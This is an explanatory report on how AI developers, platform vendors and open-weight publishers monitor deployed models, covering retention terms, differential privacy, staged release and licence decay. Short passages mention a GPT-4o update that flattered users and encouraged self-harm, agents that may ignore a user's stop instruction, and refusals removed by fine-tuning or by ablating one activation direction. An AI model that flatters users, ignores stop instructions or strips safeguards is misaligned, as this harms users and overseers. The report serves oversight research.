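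The stored record is also incomplete. If the classifier does not flag an exchange and the sampling rule does not pick it, the later search cannot find it. If a plan consists of two harmless-looking exchanges and the system samples 5% of all exchanges at random, the chance that it stores both is 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. The real sampling rule may be more effective, for example by choosing whole sessions, and a persistent user will leave more traces. But a search over flagged and sampled exchanges will probably miss some slow, careful misuse that a complete log would contain.

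OpenAI's software can search text that OpenAI's staff cannot read, but as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out, the software has to decrypt the text to scan it. OpenAI's general system for customer-managed keys, which is separate from Private Safety Processing, shows how such an arrangement can work. One key encrypts the data, and a master key encrypts that key. The master key never leaves the customer's cloud account, but the customer permits OpenAI's software to use it for encryption and decryption. The software can read the text for as long as that permission lasts.

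The customer can withdraw the permission, which ends any monitoring that depends on it. But the customer cannot easily verify what OpenAI's software does with the text after unlocking it. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible and verification the difficult part.

OpenAI's terms also include two exceptions for customers that already have zero data retention. Under one, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer if it gives advance written notice. OpenAI then stores the customer's text in encrypted logs on its infrastructure, an arrangement it calls Private Retention. People may review those logs only if the law requires it.

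The other exception, Safety Retention, goes further. OpenAI may store the exchanges that its classifiers flag and have people read them if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It can therefore examine a customer it suspects, but it must warn that customer first. OpenAI's promise to customers is much stronger than Anthropic's June rule, but it is not unconditional.

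Ordinarily, OpenAI learns only an alert's category and severity, which lets it count alerts and decide whether to restrict an account. The customer can check each alert against its own records, but outsiders can check much less. OpenAI has published a technical white paper, but as of DeepLearning.AI's August article, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or its specific criteria for unsafe use.

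### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers. Customers can switch on each of its three parts separately: storage in their own cloud account, encryption keys they manage, and fully automated review.

When all three are on, the records are stored in the customer's account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its own access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of recent traffic. Anthropic says they look for, among other things, attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen or leaked credentials. The systems send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee has to read the text.

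It is less clear where the analysis runs. One bank that Anthropic quotes keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, described the monitoring as "automated systems we provide to you", which could mean software inside the customer's account or a service that reads from it. Anthropic does not charge for the safeguards, but it warns that cloud providers may bill customers for reading, writing and moving the stored data. The possible charge for moving data suggests that the records leave the customer's storage for analysis in some set-ups.

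Anthropic has also been less specific than OpenAI about what information it receives. OpenAI says it receives a category and a severity. Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer, but its announcement leaves open whether Anthropic also receives a signal. If it doesn't, it could remain unaware of a pattern its own software found.

This matters most when the customer is the one misusing the model. Suppose the head of a small company also runs its security and uses Fable to plan a fraud. Under Anthropic's design, the alert could go directly to that person. Anthropic's immediate checks might still catch the request, but they are weakest against misuse that becomes visible only over time.

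An honest customer now has more work to do. Security teams at regulated firms have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The banks that helped with the design already have staff who investigate suspicious behaviour by insiders, and Anthropic reports that many customers wanted their own trained staff to do the review. A smaller firm may have nobody to spare. The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use these models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

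### The terms for Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026

The 30-day rule remains the default for Fable 5.2, despite headlines about a reversal. In late November, Anthropic still said Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would roll out in phases "beginning in Fall 2026". Eligible organisations can ask to use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with zero data retention until the safeguards reach them.

| Arrangement for Fable 5.2 | Who holds the stored text | For how long | Who may review it |
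|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | Anthropic | At least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Up to 30 days | AWS |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud | At least 30 days | Anthropic's terms name no reviewer |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, which operates the service | At least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Temporary zero data retention | Nobody | Not stored | Nobody |
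| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, all options on | The customer | A rolling window | The customer |

The first four rows describe the default terms. Text that comes under a safety investigation or a legal order can stay in storage longer.

In August Anthropic called a stored record essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, but since September it has temporarily let eligible customers use the same class of model without one, relying on checks that run while the model answers. Under AWS's terms for Fable 5 and 5.1, this exemption ends on 31 December 2026. After that, AWS plans to keep all of those customers' traffic for up to 30 days. It also lists storage in the customer's own account and customer-managed keys as planned features of the new safeguards.

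Eligibility also depends on what the customer builds. The exemption covers an organisation's internal applications, so a bank's research assistant for its staff could qualify. The software firm that sells a discharge-summary tool to hospitals would need terms with Anthropic that let it extend zero retention to its eligible customers, which Anthropic allows for certain products.

### What the alerts leave out

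Both new designs store each customer's records separately, so neither is well suited to finding patterns across customers. Suppose a thief obtains access keys from a bank, a retailer and a law firm, and uses each for a third of the same project. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI might receive three alerts of the same type in one week and suspect a connection, but only if each part was suspicious enough to trigger an alert. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the flags would go to the three companies, which have no particular reason to contact each other.

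OpenAI and Anthropic both want to detect misuse across accounts, but neither has said whether its automated systems can compare accounts that belong to different customers. AWS is better placed to make that comparison for Fable because it holds up to 30 days of text from its ordinary Fable customers, but it has not described such a search. The largest US banks could compare flags among themselves through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which Anthropic consulted and whose members include the banks' security chiefs.

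The alerts also do not show what happened in the world. A record can show that someone asked how to enter a computer system, but not whether anyone entered it, or whether the person had the owner's permission. A developer needs that information to judge its own detector. Two standard measures are:

precision = alerts that investigators confirm ÷ all alerts that they investigate

recall = real cases that the system flagged ÷ all real cases

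If OpenAI receives 200 alerts in one category, the detector's precision is 90% if customers confirm 180 of them, but only 10% if they confirm 20, in which case it wastes much of their time. OpenAI can't tell which is true unless customers share their findings, and they can choose not to. Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under its new design, the customer learns which alerts were real, and Anthropic depends on the customer to share that information.

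Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the cases that nobody flagged. A company might discover a break-in three months after it happened and want to know whether a model had helped. By then the 30-day record would normally be gone.

### Errors and harm to users

These terms do little for the patient whose discharge summary contained the wrong dose of methotrexate. If the software firm had used Fable 5.2 instead of Opus 4.8, AWS would have kept the prompt and the output, which could help explain the error, for up to 30 days. But AWS's service terms, as ConductAtlas reproduced them in August, allow this storage "for the sole purpose of detecting activity" that breaks AWS's rules or the developer's. Under that wording, AWS is not allowed to search the stored text for medical mistakes.

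The firm might not be able to get the text back either. For one of Bedrock's interfaces, the Responses API, AWS warns that it may keep text that the customer cannot retrieve, for use in safety review. The firm's own log would still be the most practical source of the text.

Storage in the customer's account could help a little more. Under Anthropic's new design, the firm would have recent exchanges in its own cloud and might use them to investigate a complaint. OpenAI's version would help less because it would probably store the faulty summary only if the sampling rule picked it. Either way, the firm could get a fuller record by keeping ordinary logs. The hospital, which is the firm's customer and not the developer's, would still have to ask for access.

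Both developers are also concerned about one type of failure by the model itself. Anthropic gives "autonomous misbehavior" as a reason for its safeguards, alongside misuse. OpenAI wants its monitoring to help keep agents within the authority that users gave them. An automated search has a reasonable chance of finding such failures because much of the evidence is in the record. For example, if a user tells an agent to stop, the agent's next action shows whether it did. It is still uncertain whether the developers' systems cover these failures, because the signals that Anthropic lists for its new system all concern misuse or stolen credentials, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't list alert categories.

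Neither company required customers to report wrong answers or injuries when it introduced its new system. If the hospital traces an overdose to a summary, it can tell the software firm, which can tell AWS or Anthropic, but these monitoring arrangements don't require either report.

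## Models built into phones and computers

OpenAI and Anthropic can search for misuse because prompts reach a server. Prompts to a model built into a phone's operating system or a web browser may never leave the device. But the company that supplies the operating system or browser still controls the software around the model. It can build measurements into that software and replace the model remotely.

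### How a built-in model runs

Apple introduced its current models, which it built with Google, in June 2026. Two of them run on the device. The smaller, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion parameters, or weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, too many for a phone's working memory, so the device keeps the full model in flash storage. For each prompt, a small part of the model selects and loads the sections that suit the request, so between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time. Apple devices send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute, a server system designed to keep nothing after it has answered.

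On Android, Google's Gemini Nano runs inside a system service called AICore. An app passes a prompt to AICore, which applies safety filters, runs the model, filters the output and returns it. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, AICore keeps no record of inputs or outputs and has no direct internet access. It downloads models through a separate, open-source component.

Google also supplies Gemini Nano with desktop Chrome. The first time a website or browser feature calls the model, Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor and downloads a larger or smaller version to match. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome’s Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* reports that the download can take up to 4GB. Voss, a software developer, found that any website can call the model without asking the user's permission.

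### What the vendor learns by default

Apple (2025) gives the example of 7 Minute Workout, a third-party app that uses the built-in model to create exercise routines. Users can ask it to avoid exercises that would aggravate an injury. Suppose someone with a bad knee does this and the model still suggests jumping lunges.

Apple learns very little about how apps use its on-device model. In the forum thread *Apple's PCC + Foundation Models*, an Apple employee explained that Apple counts an app's calls to the model but logs nothing else about the computation, so it has neither the request nor the output. The employee also said that outside apps never reach Apple's servers. That is out of date, because Apple opened its cloud models to some outside developers in June 2026, according to heise online's *Apple releases large cloud model for free to smaller developers*. For requests that reach Private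 Cloud Compute, Apple may collect the approximate size, the feature used and the time taken, but not the content.

Google collects more about third-party Android apps, though also without the content. The metrics it lists are the app's name and version, the phone model, the response time, the size of the input and output, the configured languages and any error codes. Google's *Terms & Privacy* lists detecting misuse as one purpose of these metrics. They might reveal that an app is suddenly making far more calls than usual, but not what the calls are for.

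The vendor therefore has a rough measure of exposure but no record of the incidents. An error code shows that the model failed to load or to finish, but the call that produced the jumping lunges would count as successful. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, make the same point about Google's own products. A developer can know that a model is running without knowing whether a translation model translates new slang poorly, or whether people ignore suggested replies because the replies are socially awkward.

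### What outside apps have to report

Application builders have few duties to report to the vendor. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service* forbids using the API in clinical practice or to give medical advice, and makes the builder responsible for informing users about Google's metrics. It does not require the builder to report how people use the app or whether the app has harmed someone.

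Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces Apple's clause on its built-in model. The clause requires developers to follow Apple's acceptable-use rules, maintain "reasonable guardrails" and keep their adapters compatible with the current model. In its enterprise developer agreement, Apple (2025) defines an adapter as something that fine-tunes the built-in model for a permitted purpose. The clause does not mention incident reports.

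Builders can report problems voluntarily. Apple's *logFeedbackAttachment(sentiment:issues:desiredOutput:)* describes a function that puts the prompts, answers and builder's comments into a file the builder can send to Apple. In another forum thread, *Foundation Models*, Apple staff say that without such a transcript they "can hardly take any action".

The builder can supply one because its own code sends the prompt and receives the answer. But some builders choose a built-in model so they can promise users that nothing leaves the phone. A fitness app maker that keeps that promise knows no more about the bad knee than Apple does, unless the user complains.

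### What users can agree to share

Apple provides a Report a Concern button for its own features. Apple receives any text and attachments the user leaves in the report, along with the device model, the operating system version and the AI model version. A single report can therefore contain most of what an engineer needs to reproduce a fault. Apple's *Report a Concern & Privacy* says that Apple may keep the information linked to the user for up to a year.

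The button works only while the response is on the screen. Someone who misses a meeting because a summary gave the wrong time may no longer have the summary to report. People also report only the errors they notice, so the number of reports doesn't reliably show how many errors occur.

Users can also opt in to Device Analytics, which covers performance and app use. According to Apple's *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025), Apple leaves personal data out, removes it before sending the report, or protects it with techniques such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a result can reveal about any one person. A vendor can use differential privacy to learn about the content of prompts without collecting them, but it also makes rare events hard to see.

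### Randomised response

The simplest differentially private method is randomised response. Suppose Apple asks a million phones whether their owners have used an AI feature for a particular purpose. Each phone sends the true answer with probability *p* and the opposite answer otherwise. If *p* is 0.75, about a quarter of the phones send the wrong answer, and Apple cannot tell which.

Apple can still estimate the overall share, because it knows how often phones give the wrong answer:

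observed share = true share × *p* + (1 − true share) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for the true share gives:

estimated share = (observed share − (1 − *p*)) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

If 30% of the phones report yes, the estimate is (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5, or 10%.

The privacy parameter, written ε (epsilon), is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Here it is ln 3, or about 1.1, so a phone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to report yes as a phone whose true answer is no. A smaller ε gives more privacy. This method is *local* differential privacy, because each phone adds the randomness before sending anything. *A Survey on Federated Analytics* (2024) explains that the local version assumes the server is untrusted, while the *central* version protects results computed from a database that already holds everyone's data.

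The price is a less accurate estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is

√(observed share × (1 − observed share) ÷ number of phones) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

With a million phones and *p* = 0.75, this comes to about 0.09 percentage points in each of the following cases.

| True share | Phones concerned | Expected yes reports | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.8% to 10.2% |
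| 0.1% | 1,000 | 250,500 | −0.07% to 0.27% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 250,005 | −0.17% to 0.17% |

Apple would measure the first behaviour well but could barely distinguish the second from zero. With no real cases, it would expect 250,000 yes reports, and chance alone typically moves that total by about 430. A thousand real cases would add only 500. Apple could not detect the ten cases in the last row.

Adding phones improves the estimate only slowly. For the true share of phones with a behaviour to be two standard errors above zero, Apple needs roughly 3 ÷ (true share)² phones. That means 3 million phones if the behaviour occurs on one in 1,000, and 30 billion, or several for every person alive, if it occurs on one in 100,000.

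Apple could instead have phones send the true answer more often. At *p* = 0.95 the standard error falls to about 0.02 points, so the 0.1% case would be clear, though the ten cases would still be undetectable. This would weaken users' privacy, because a true yes would be 19 times as likely as a true no to produce a yes report. Asking the same phones repeatedly also erodes privacy, and Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* describes a privacy budget for each contribution to limit this.

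This is a serious weakness for safety monitoring, where the worst failures may be rare. If a built-in model gave dangerous advice on ten phones in a million, randomised response would probably never detect it. A phone can also report only what its software can check. It can search a prompt for the word "dinosaur", but it would need a second, reliable model to recognise that an exercise routine is bad for an injured knee.

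### How Apple polls phones about AI features

In April 2025 Apple described a related method for Genmoji, which generates custom emoji from a text prompt. Apple polls randomly chosen phones among those that share Device Analytics to check whether a particular fragment of a prompt has appeared on them. A phone may return the true result, a different fragment chosen at random or no match. Apple sets the amount of randomness so that it can see a term only when hundreds of people use it. This helps Apple test its image model on popular requests, but by design it would also hide a harmful request made by only fifty people.

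Longer texts such as emails need a different approach:

1. Apple has a language model write a large set of artificial emails, and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as topic and length.
2. It sends the embeddings to a small number of participating phones.
3. Each phone compares them with a sample of its owner's recent emails and picks the closest.
4. The phone sends back its choice with added randomness, and Apple learns which artificial emails phones chose most often overall.

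Apple can then test its email summaries on realistic topics. But the phones report what people write about, not whether the summaries were correct, so Apple still has to use the artificial emails to judge quality.

Apple's account gives no ε for either method, and its only indication of how rare a term can be is "hundreds of people". Apple published more about an earlier photo feature that learned which kinds of scenes people photograph in which places. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* reports groups of 150,000 and frequencies for 4.5 million combinations of place and category.

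### How Google analyses recordings

Google has gone further with Recorder, an app for its Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. It uses federated analytics, which computes statistics from data on many devices without showing an analyst any individual's data. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe the process:

1. If the user has turned on a setting named "Improve for everyone", the phone may encrypt a transcript and upload it with a list of the programs allowed to process it.
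2. The transcript goes to a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a server's processor and memory that Google's staff cannot look into. A key service in another such environment releases the decryption key only to the listed programs.
3. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts each transcript into a category such as "reminder" or "business meeting".
4. Another program adds up the categories and puts noise on the totals, and Google receives only the result.

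This is central differential privacy, which is much more accurate because it adds noise to the total instead of to every answer. Google used ε = 1 for a chart of recording topics. At that setting, the standard noise for a simple count, with one contribution per phone, has a standard deviation of about 1.4 phones. Randomised response, at a similar ε, was off by about 900 in a million. Researchers at Apple acknowledge in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) that local methods need little trust but are provably limited in what they can measure.

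Rare failures are still hard to detect. If analysts do not name the categories in advance, the system has to withhold the rare ones, because a label that came from a single recording could expose the person who made it. Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* gives the example of an "alien encounter", which the system does not release. Google has a better chance of finding a failure it already knows to look for. But a batch holds on the order of 100,000 inputs, so a failure in one recording in 100,000 would appear about once per batch, and the noise would hide it. If the language model also mislabelled one ordinary recording in a thousand, there would be about 100 false cases for each real one.

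Lagzdin and Ramage suggest that a second model inside the protected hardware could grade Recorder's summaries. Google could then estimate how often the summaries are wrong, an estimate Apple's polling cannot provide. Tandon's June 2026 presentation still listed detailed grading as something faster hardware would make possible.

Lagzdin and Ramage describe ε = 1 as protection for each user, but Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues say in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) that the system treats each upload as a separate unit. If a phone contributes five uploads to the same chart, the combined ε for its owner could be as high as 5. To protect the user as a whole, Google has to control how often each phone uploads.

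Outsiders can at least check much of the design. Google publishes the code, and phones upload data only if a public log lists the key service's software and the rules for processing the data. This partly solves the verification problem that OpenAI's customers face. The hardware is weaker, because researchers regularly find ways to infer protected data from clues such as timing and memory access. Gascón and Raykova therefore add a layer of encryption that lets the server decrypt only the combined total. Google is introducing it for SafetyCore, an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content.

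### Updates without feedback

A platform vendor can often correct a built-in model quickly, which the publisher of downloadable weights cannot do for copies on other people's computers. Chrome checks for a new version of Gemini Nano each time the browser starts, and for new adapters every day, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). The browser downloads the complete new model in the background, then uses it from the next request. On Android, AICore manages the updates.

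Application builders have less control. A website's code cannot read which version of Gemini Nano it is using, and Google hides this on purpose, as Thomas Steiner of Google explains in a mailing list exchange (Ellis and Steiner, 2025). If a user complains about an earlier answer, the builder may not know that Chrome has since replaced the model. The user can look up the current version on an internal Chrome page, but only if they know the page exists. On Apple devices, an app may stop working with the current operating system if its adapter does not work with the current model.

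The vendor of an on-device model may not be able to measure whether an update has helped. Suppose Google retrains Gemini Nano to leave fewer names out of summaries, but the new version gets more dates wrong. Response times and error codes could stay the same. Google would have to find the mistake through its own tests, complaints, or data from people who had agreed to share it.

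## What developers can observe after releasing model weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run the model on computers the developer doesn't know about, without sending it any prompts or answers. The developer also can't replace the model on those computers. Google learns little about how people use Gemini Nano, but it can still replace the model on their phones and computers.

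If the software firm in the methotrexate case had downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own server, the firm could have logged every prompt and draft, and the hospital would still have had the signed summary. But the developer might not have known that either organization existed.

Some of the developer's safeguards are also easy to remove. Hosted models often run behind filters, which are separate programs that block harmful prompts and answers. A developer can publish its filters along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs the model can switch them off. Removing the refusals trained into the model itself takes more work. People do it by fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, and Casper and colleagues report that there are thousands of open-weight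 text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its own letters could make it less safe without noticing, and the developer would not find out either.

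Flaws are also hard to correct after release. If the developer discovers that its model confuses weekly and daily doses, it can publish new weights, but the software firm has to hear about them, install them and repeat any fine-tuning it did on the old version. The developer of an open-weight model has no complete list of users to warn, whereas Airbus knows which airlines bought its aircraft.

### The GPT-4o update and gpt-oss

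In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran on its own servers. According to Casper and colleagues, outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version without ChatGPT users having to install anything.

That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, to remove the old one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, says such removals are a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a determined person can find a copy elsewhere, and copies already downloaded keep working. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b alone at more than 3 million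 a month.

In the GPT-4o case, outsiders found the fault, and they can test open weights at least as thoroughly as a hosted model. Open release therefore makes a fault like this harder to repair, but not necessarily harder to find. It does make deliberate misuse harder to detect, because the evidence is often in the requests, which the developer of a downloaded model does not receive.

### Hosted copies and private copies

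Whether anyone can monitor a copy of an open-weight model depends on where it runs. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts that OpenAI offered gpt-oss for download and, at the same time, through Microsoft's Azure cloud. A company that uses the Azure version sends its prompts to Microsoft, which can check them for abuse much as it would with a closed model. But the US government can run gpt-oss on a classified network with no outside connection, without having any relationship with OpenAI.

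| Who runs the open weights | Who receives the prompts and answers | What the developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, as a paid service | The developer | Whatever its terms let it log |
| Another commercial host | The host | What the host agrees to share |
| The user, on owned or rented machines | The user | What the user reports |

A single model can be in all three rows. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, sells access to its GLM-5.3 model through its API, but other companies can also host the model, and anyone can download it. Z.ai's logs therefore cover only part of the model's use, and someone with bad intentions would probably use the model where Z.ai can't log it.

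Commercial hosts can keep logs, but some leave prompt logging off by default, as Google Cloud does for Google's own open models. A bank that runs GLM-5.3 on its own servers can log every request, but no other company sees the log unless the bank shares it.

The larger a model is, the fewer people can run it privately. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which at one byte each need about 750 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. In early September 2026 its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, listed 37 quantised versions, which store the numbers less precisely to save space, but even at half a byte per parameter the model would need about 375 gigabytes. Many people who want to use the largest open models will therefore go through a host, which may keep a record of their requests. Organisations with enough money and skill can avoid this by renting machines and running the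 model themselves. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from such groups.

### Why users want private copies

For many users, the lack of outside records is a reason to choose open weights. A hospital that runs a model in its own building does not have to send patient notes to a software firm, a cloud company or a developer, so it avoids most of the disputes about retention described earlier.

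Local control also protects users from decisions made elsewhere. Chang reported in the *South China Morning Post* that Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 coincided with a US order to suspend top American models overseas. A company abroad that depended on one of those models could lose access, but neither a government nor the developer can recall or switch off weights that the company has already downloaded.

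Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in to its own systems after the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Filters hinder investigators as well as attackers when they can't distinguish between them.

Open weights also let outsiders examine how a model works. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, cites researchers who found that they could remove a model's refusals by changing a single direction in its internal activity. Thinking Machines argues that they learned how shallow these safeguards were only because they could study open weights directly. The finding helps developers build better safeguards, but it also helps people who want to remove the existing ones.

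*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that restricting open models would, on its own, push the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern. This is plausible where users would otherwise go through a commercial host that keeps logs, but less so where they already run the model privately, because little of that use is visible now.

### What a developer can still find out

Tse and colleagues suggest three indirect sources of information for monitoring models after release, but acknowledge that these still leave a gap. Their framework, published in November 2026, is a joint project of Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation. Z.ai has a commercial interest in open release, which makes its admission of the gap somewhat more credible.

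A developer can look for signs of how its open model is being misused in the abuse of comparable hosted models. If people start asking a closed coding model to chain several software flaws into one attack, some users of downloaded models are probably trying the same thing. Abuse of hosted models can indicate the kind of misuse but not its frequency, because people who want to avoid monitoring have a reason to choose the downloaded model. The relevant records may also belong to a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic have been designing systems that keep much of this evidence with their customers, so the two companies will have less to share.

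Publicly hosted derivatives are easier to study. A derivative is a model made from another, for example by fine-tuning it or merging it with a different model. If someone uploads a version of GLM-5.3 that does not refuse requests, Z.ai can download and test it. But Z.ai cannot test versions that people keep private, and it may overlook a public one whose maker does not name the original, unless a watermark or fingerprint reveals its origin.

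Developers can also share warnings about incidents. In August 2026, Axios reported, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. A developer could learn from such a report about misuse that its own systems could not detect. But without knowing how much its model was used, the developer could not tell whether a rise in such reports meant that a larger share of use was misuse or only that the model was being used more.

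### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Evidence of abuse on closed models is most useful as a warning if it appears before people can download a model with similar abilities. The time open models take to match closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how much warning there is.

| Source | Estimated lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
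| Singapore Consensus | "Only several months" |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months on public benchmarks, 8–10 on private ones |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Less than a year |
| Interconnects | 6–18 months |

The research group Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at three months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also relies on Epoch AI's work, so its estimate is not independent confirmation. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a range for earlier generations of models.

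The difference between public and private benchmarks in *How far behind are open models?* matters more. Developers can train on a public test's questions, or on similar ones, more easily than they can for a test they have not seen. If open models have benefited more from such training than closed models, the shorter lag estimates from public benchmarks make open models look closer to closed ones than they are in practice.

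An average can also hide large differences between skills. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known software flaws. It scored slightly higher than the Anthropic and OpenAI models in the comparison, so there was no lag on this skill. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, while the best closed model scored 78%.

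*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an independent test of Kimi K3, another leading Chinese open model. In July 2026 the American and British AI safety institutes found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice on the target system in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of about 20. There was still a good deal of warning time for the most serious attacks that summer, but GLM-5.3 came out a month later and scored much higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's comparison.

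### Staged release as the last period of direct observation

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer the model through its own service, where it sees the requests. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that at this stage the developer can still update its filters, revoke a user's access or shut the model down. It loses these options for copies that other people download and run.

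Z.ai took this approach with GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Z.ai wrote on the model's page that this ability had developed faster than it expected during training. The release went through several steps:

1. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled environments.
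2. Z.ai gave more users access through its API.
3. It published the weights after it had finished its safety evaluations and release preparations.

According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Concordia AI researcher Gabriel Wagner said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

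Two weeks of observation can reveal common problems but not rare ones. Suppose the partners run *n* independent tasks and never see a particular failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so a model that completes 30,000 test tasks without a failure could still fail once in every 10,000 tasks. If people then ran a million tasks a day on downloaded copies, that rate would produce 100 failures a day, and Z.ai would see none of them directly.

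The calculation also assumes that later users resemble the testers, which is unlikely because vetted partners have no reason to strip out the safeguards and sell the modified model. People also find new uses for a model after its release. In late October, about two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which the model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

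Thinking Machines proposes a longer sequence, in which a developer would start with API access for a small group, widen it to the public under monitoring, and publish the weights if the evidence supports it. The developer could also offer hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train their own versions of the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can monitor how customers change the model, which an ordinary API does not reveal, and can still revoke their access. This is probably as close as a developer can get to observing how people will use open weights.

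Thinking Machines did not follow this sequence with its own first model, Inkling. It released the full weights when it introduced the model in July 2026, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Willison (2026) reported in *Inkling* that the company held back the weights of a smaller version, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing them.

The company relied on pre-release tests for both models. It ran its own evaluations and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. It also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then measured how much they could help with weapons or cyberattacks. These versions performed about as well as open models that people could already download, and the company concluded that releasing the models would add little risk.

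This was a reasonable way to decide about models below the frontier. But monitored access would have shown what people tried to do with the models, which the capability tests did not measure. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should be required to move a model from one stage to the next.

### Whether licence terms survive in derivatives

A developer could also, in principle, use the licence to forbid certain uses or require users to report serious incidents. Meta's Llama licence restricts how people may use the model. But OpenAI released gpt-oss and Thinking Machines released Inkling under Apache 2.0, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Both licences let people use, change and redistribute a model with few conditions, and neither requires them to send the developer usage data.

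Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, studied what happens to restrictions when a developer does set them. They collected information on 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one derived from it. They used a program to search the licence texts for ethical restrictions, such as a ban on surveillance or malware. In a test on 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model, 96% of the licences the program flagged contained restrictions, and it found 91% of the licences that had them.

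The study followed 1,916 original models with such restrictions and 133,812 of their descendants. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved about every 1.31 steps. Each step is a new version made from the previous one, such as a fine-tuned version of the original or a compressed copy of that fine-tuned version. New versions inherit a model's abilities through its weights, but a restriction remains visible only if each person who uploads a new version restates it.

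Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out which licence terms apply to a descendant. They counted a model as undecidable if it had no recognisable licence, if one of its ancestors had none, or if it merged models whose conflicting terms could not be reconciled using public evidence. By the seventh step, which they call the "governance horizon", only 9% of models remained decidable. They define the horizon as the depth at which the decidable share falls below 20%.

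An outsider could establish which restrictions applied to only 38% of direct derivatives, the models one step from the original. The share then fluctuated, at times passing 50% between the second and fourth steps, before dropping to 26% at the sixth.

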